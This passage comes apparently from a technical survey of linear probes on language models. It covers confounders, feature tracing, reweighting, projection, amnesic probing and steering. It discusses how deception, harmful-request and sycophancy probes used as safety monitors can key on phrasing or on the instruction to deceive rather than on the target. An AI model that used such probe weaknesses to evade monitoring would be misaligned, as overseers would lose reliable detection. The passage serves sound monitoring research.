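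This is strong evidence that phrasing affects the scores, but harmful content may affect them too, because replacing it brought 21% to 36% of the requests below the threshold. Rewording could also lower every score, for instance because GPT-4o's phrasing resembles the harmless training data. Applying the same rewording to the harmful originals tests this. If they also fall below the threshold, phrasing affects the scores more than content does.

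The persona and compliance tests for lie probes worked in the same way, and they exposed failures that ordinary test sets had hidden.

### Tracing what feeds the probe

All of these checks treat the probed model as a closed box. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead traced probe scores back to features inside Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLP steps with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates each step's output as a sum of a few active features:

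```
MLP(x) ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + b
```

If feature i has strength f_i and adds direction d_i to the residual stream, it directly contributes f_i (w·d_i) to the score of a probe with direction w. The tracing also follows indirect effects through later layers, holding attention and the other nonlinear steps fixed. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

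The toxicity probe was built from pairs of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, so topic could not predict the label. The two versions still differed in vocabulary, because the rewrites left out the offensive words. Two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal that the researchers could trace. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. A regression using only the presence or absence of 100 features in a prompt predicted the probe's scores with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Offensive vocabulary is partly a legitimate cue for toxicity, but it can make the probe wrongly flag a news report that quotes an insult.

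The other probes depended on features with weaker links to their targets:

- For sentiment, the most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 prompts and responded about equally to positive and negative texts. It seems to mark film reviews, the source of the training data.
- For truth, one important feature responded to the names of cities and countries. The training data included statements about cities.
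- For reasoning, one feature appeared in the traces of 71 prompts that required several steps and in none that required simple recall. It responded to choices such as "formal or casual", which suggests that the two question sets differ in phrasing as well as difficulty.

Palit and colleagues checked whether the traced features mattered by switching off those that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's next word. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3. The descriptions of features are less reliable than the traces. One first-layer feature is described as a detector of slurs in the toxicity analysis and as a marker of film-review language in the sentiment analysis, so at least one description is incomplete. Tracing also misses anything the transcoder fails to represent. At the sentiment probe's best layer, the presence of traced features explained only 8% of the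 variation in the probe's scores.

### Balancing and reweighting

If the checks find a confounder, the simplest remedy is to make it equally common in both classes. Suppose 95% of the harmful requests in a dataset are commands and 95% of the harmless ones are questions. The researcher can discard examples until the four groups (harmful commands, harmful questions, harmless commands and harmless questions) are the same size. Or the researcher can keep every example and weight its loss by N / (G n_g), where N is the number of examples, G is the number of groups and n_g is the size of the example's group.

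| Group | Examples | Kept when balancing | Weight when reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 475 | 25 | 0.53 |
| Harmful questions | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless commands | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless questions | 475 | 25 | 0.53 |

Balancing throws away 90% of the data. Reweighting keeps all of it, but each rare example now counts as much as 19 common ones, so a few wrong labels in a rare group can do a lot of damage. The loss of precision is also considerable. A standard estimate of the effective number of examples is:

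```
(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 5,263 = 190
```

Reweighting the training examples can fail completely when a linear probe separates them perfectly, because logistic regression without a penalty then moves towards the maximum-margin direction regardless of the example weights. These weights have a lasting effect only if the researcher adds an L2 penalty or stops training early.

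Both remedies require a label for the confounder and at least a few examples in every group. Reweighting can't help if the dataset contains no harmless commands. The number of groups doubles with each additional yes-or-no confounder. Five confounders and two classes make 64 groups, so a dataset of 1,000 examples has only about 16 per group even if they are spread evenly. Balancing each confounder separately needs less data, but a probe can still exploit a combination of confounders, such as short commands.

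Accuracy often falls after balancing, as it did in the earlier two-feature example, from 99.9% to 84%, when the probe used only the target. The lower figure is a better estimate of performance when the confounder is no longer correlated with the label.

### Adding counterexamples and sources

When a group has no examples, someone has to write them. Kumar added answers in four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on those four rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse to 0.485 was an artefact of narrow training data. But for the 27B model, most of the recovery came before Kumar added any styles, apparently because the probe read a different layer. Sarcasm remained the hardest of the four test styles, with an AUROC of about 0.93.

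Counterexamples take time to write and check. If a language model writes them for only one class, the probe can learn that model's style instead of the intended concept. Generating counterexamples for both classes in the same way avoids this.

When the artefact is a difference in formatting, removing that difference can be enough. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the format before training, their detectors' average F1 score on collections without the artefact rose from 0.33 to 0.65. An operator would have to check that a probe trained on standardised text still works on live text, which keeps its original format.

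Training on several sources can stop a probe from relying on confounders that nobody has identified, if their relation to the label varies between sources. It helps less when each source supplies only one class, because the probe can then learn to recognise the sources. Only four of the 13 datasets that David and Fomin used contain both harmful and harmless texts.

David and Fomin also improved transfer without new data. They appended a short instruction to each request, asking the model to classify it, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, AUROC on a 100-point scale rose by an average of 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well, so naming the target was not essential. But an instruction merely to read the message carefully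 reduced AUROC on one dataset from 83 to 63, so the wording still matters. The instruction adds about 29 tokens to each request.

### Projecting a confounder out

Projection removes a confounder from the activations and leaves the examples as they are. If u is a vector of length 1 in the confounder's direction, the new activation is:

```
x' = x − (u·x) u
```

A linear probe trained on x' can no longer use anything along u. The method needs little computation and works on live activations. It can also test whether a probe relies on a confound. Kumar suspected that deception probes might only measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing everything in the activations that varied linearly with this uncertainty reduced AUROC by at most 0.004 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence against the idea.

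Projection works only if the estimate of u, the confounder's direction, is accurate. In the two-feature example, the target and the confounder always agree in training, and the class means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Estimating u from these data gives a vector proportional to (1, 3), which also has a component along the target's direction. Projecting it out moves both class means to zero, and a linear probe can do no better than guess. Estimating u from separate data, in which the confounder varies independently of the target, gives (0, 1), and projecting that out leaves the target intact.

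Removing a single direction may also not be enough. If the model represents the confounder along several directions, a linear probe can use the ones that remain, and an MLP may recover the confounder from nonlinear traces. Removing more directions increases the risk of removing the target too, as the experiments with negation words showed.

### Confounders that nobody has tested

Kumar's deception probes passed several of these checks. The text classifier performed close to chance, removing the uncertainty signal made almost no difference, and probes trained with added styles worked on new ones. But 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes scored these failed lies as high as the successful ones, with an AUROC in the 4B model of 0.999 for answers that contained the truth and 0.998 for those that did not.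 The probes seem to detect the instruction to deceive, or an intention that it creates, rather than whether the answer is false.

The earlier checks could not reveal this because all of them kept the same link between instruction and label. A test exposes a confounder only if it changes how the confounder relates to the label. An activation in the 27B model has 5,376 numbers, while the training set (1,200 examples) and the eight style tests (3,200 examples) provide only 4,400 examples in total. The probe's weights could therefore change in at least 976 independent directions without altering its score on any of these examples, so two probes that agree on all of them can still disagree on a new text.

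A penalty on large weights selects the one of these probes with the smallest weights, which may not be the one that follows the target. Kumar concludes that separating deception from the instruction to deceive would require a dataset in which models deceive without a system prompt telling them to.

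## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can read a property correctly from a model's activations even if the property has no effect on the model's output. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Encoded but unused

Information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If the later layers give no weight to the direction that carries a property, changing the property along that direction does not change the output. As one example of such unused information, Barez and colleagues mention what is left over from earlier processing.

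In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed models for properties that could not help with the models' training task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some encoders, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained other encoders on the same number of pairs from the full dataset.

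An MLP then predicted each property from the encoders' sentence vectors, on data where guessing gives 50%. These are the accuracies for an encoder that averages a recurrent network's activations over all words:

| Property | Varied during the encoder's training | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

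Holding the property constant in training lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points across four types of encoder. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense was only about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

The automatic labels that Ravichander and colleagues used to select sentences matched the probing benchmark's labels in only 88% to 89% of cases, so the control probably left some variation. The full dataset may also require little knowledge of tense, in which case learning it would have helped neither group of encoders much. But the results show that 83% accuracy is poor evidence that a model needs tense for its task.

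A synthetic test removed these complications. The model's main task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. With smaller encoders, the probe's accuracy fell but accuracy on the main task stayed the same, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network keep information the task doesn't require.

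### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. They use the same projection that removes a confounder, written here for a probe direction w of any length:

```
h' = h − (h·w / |w|²) w
```

Suppose h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1). Then h·w = 4 and |w|² = 2, so:

```
h' = (3, 1) − 2 (1, 1) = (1, −1)
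```

The probe's score falls from 4 to 0. If the rest of the model subtracts the second number from the first, the output is 2 before and after, so the model does not use this direction. If the output is the first number, it falls from 3 to 1.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test with these steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and project its directions out of the activations.
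2. Train a new probe on the result and project out its directions too. Repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
3. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and measure its performance on its own task.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.
5. Give the model the correct labels for the property as an extra input and retrain its output layer. If performance does not recover, the projection removed more than the property.

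The test used the last layer of BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted the words of a text with about 94% accuracy from input that included those words. The last two columns give its accuracy after the removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
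| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses. The probe for the starts of phrases beat the majority-class baseline by 26 points, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. The probe for named entities beat that baseline by only 7 points, but removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points.

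Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence is weak. They removed 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions in this version of BERT, which destroys nearly all the information whichever directions are chosen. Supplying the correct relations restored accuracy only to 74%, so the removal had destroyed other information as well.

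The evidence for parts of speech is much better. In a version of the test where BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about the 12 classes reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also began to put nouns and verbs where function words belonged, predicting "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence. One would expect such errors from a model that can no longer use part-of-speech information.

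The result for phrases applies only to the last layer and to visible words. With hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removal at layer 6 did the most damage. Probing each layer can also miss the layers where a property matters most. With hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

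Belinkov describes another intervention, with a more encouraging result for probes. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues took a probe that predicted whether subject and verb were singular or plural, and used its gradients to adjust a language model's activations. This had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The two studies are compatible, since probes sometimes, but not always, find features that the model uses.

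### Adding a direction

Steering adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

```
h' = h + a w
```

The constant a sets the strength of the added direction. If a direction represents deception and the model uses it, adding the direction should make the model more deceptive. The researcher should compare this change with the effect of a random direction that disturbs the model equally. A positive result shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model normally relies on it.

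In a related test, activation patching, the researcher copies a value from a real example instead of choosing a strength. They run the model on one text with the property and one without, then replace the component along w in the second text's activation with the component from the first. If the output for the second text then shifts towards the property, the model uses the information along w. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes methods that change the encoded information from amnesic methods, which only remove it.

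The direction that detects a property best may be a poor one for steering. In the earlier example, truth adds (1, 0) to an activation, an unrelated feature adds (2, 2), and LDA finds the direction (1, −1). This direction is a mixture of the two:

```
(1, −1) = 2 (1, 0) − ½ (2, 2)
```

Steering along the logistic regression direction makes the statement seem more true but also changes the unrelated feature. Steering along the difference of means, (1, 0), changes only the truth feature. This could explain why the difference of means worked better than logistic regression for steering the smaller model in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

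### Two comparisons from 2026

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

```
w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)
```

A small λ gives a direction that fully accounts for how activations vary within each class, as LDA does, while a very large λ gives the difference of means. The study compared 13 values of λ and the difference of means itself for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

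Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so the study compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. It measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones.

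In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering. Probes detected concepts best when λ was about one to three times the average within-class variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times the variance, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means.

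How well a probe's direction steers the model depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% larger effect. This gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the study used the same kind of text to fit the directions and to steer, so it was probably due largely to the mismatch in texts.

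The study repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe directions. That count includes any ties, so it doesn't show that the best directions differed in all 59. The study calculated all its directions by formula, and probes trained in other ways might behave differently.

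*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B. It tested five probes as detectors and three of them as steering directions, each scaled so that a strength of 1 moved the average negative activation to the average positive one.

To measure steering, the study had the model read a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. With d as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is:

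```
effect = (d_steered − d_negative) / (d_positive − d_negative)
```

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model judged the steered negatives like real positives. The table shows the best directions on data that differed from the training set:

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 0.722 | Difference of means |
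| High stakes | Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 0.774 | Difference of means |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Attention probe |

The best detector was never the best steering direction, but this is uncertain for sycophancy, because the study did not steer with the best detector. For high stakes and sycophancy, the study detected at layers 20 and 19, respectively, but steered at layers 6 to 10, with directions fitted separately at each layer. These results therefore compare methods of finding a direction and do not show whether the model uses the exact direction that the detector reads. The study also chose both sets of layers using the difference of means, which slightly favored that method.

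Steering that changed the model's judgement did not always change its behaviour. On high-stakes conversations, steering with the difference of means at strength 2 had an effect of 1.34 on the yes-or-no question. But when the model wrote its own replies, their average rating for high-stakes content rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. A single language model rated 24 replies per setting, and the study did not check its ratings against human ratings.

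### How an intervention can mislead

Removing a direction can also remove information that is only correlated with the property. For example, the second number in the earlier activation (3, 1) might represent the property and the first a confounder. A probe trained on data where the two agree may learn w = (1, 1). If the model uses only the confounder, removing w still changes its output from 3 to 1, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma's experiment with negation words showed this kind of damage. Random directions don't control for it because they are no more likely to remove the confounder than anything else.

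If removing a property from one part of a model leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use that property, because it may hold another copy elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn. When the words were visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers can apparently recover the property from the nonlinear traces that linear removal leaves.

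Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. Suppose the component of the activations along w is about +5 when a property is present and −5 when it is absent. Steering a positive example with a strength of 10 moves this component to 15, far outside the normal range. Projection sets it to 0, which is between the two usual values but equally unusual. In either case, the output may change because the activation is unusual rather than because the model uses the property. Patching keeps the component at a value that occurs naturally, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

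The sycophancy results show how hard this problem can be to recognise. On maths questions, steering with the difference of means at strength 1 raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but the effect on the yes-or-no question was −0.92, and the coherence rating was 4.2, compared with 9.2 at half the strength. At strength 2, coherence fell to 1, the minimum. With deception, steering with the difference of means in either direction could make the model more likely to call an honest transcript deceptive, so the cause may be general disruption.

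Steering along a random direction helps measure such disruption. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, steering along the difference of means raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Most of the increase was therefore specific to the direction, but an arbitrary push also changed some uncertain answers. Directions with equal side effects on neutral text may still disrupt the model by different amounts on the questions themselves.

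### When an operator needs such a test

If an operator only wants to detect harmful requests, testing the probe on new data is enough, whether or not the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the sleeper-agent probe, which was meant to flag danger, not explain its mechanism. An intervention can't replace these tests. The difference of means, for example, steered truthfulness much better than the best probe did but would make a worse detector.

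An operator needs an intervention test before using a probe's direction to change the model's behaviour. The test should measure the behaviour the operator wants to change in the model's own replies, and check for damage to other abilities. An investigator also needs an intervention test to claim that a model refused a request because it recognised harm.

Detection and steering can also use different directions in the same system. In the "I don't know" experiment, one version steered only when a probe predicted that the model could not reach a correct answer. In Llama, this reduced the share of correct answers lost to "I don't know" from 7% to 2% and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. In Qwen, it reduced the loss from 3% to 0.8% and kept 84% of the benefit. In Gemma, the loss was already below 1%, so the probe had little to improve. A simpler rule, which steered when the model was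 uncertain about the first token of its answer, worked better than the probe in Llama but failed the study's test in the other two models. An operator should compare the probe with such a rule before adding the probe to the system.
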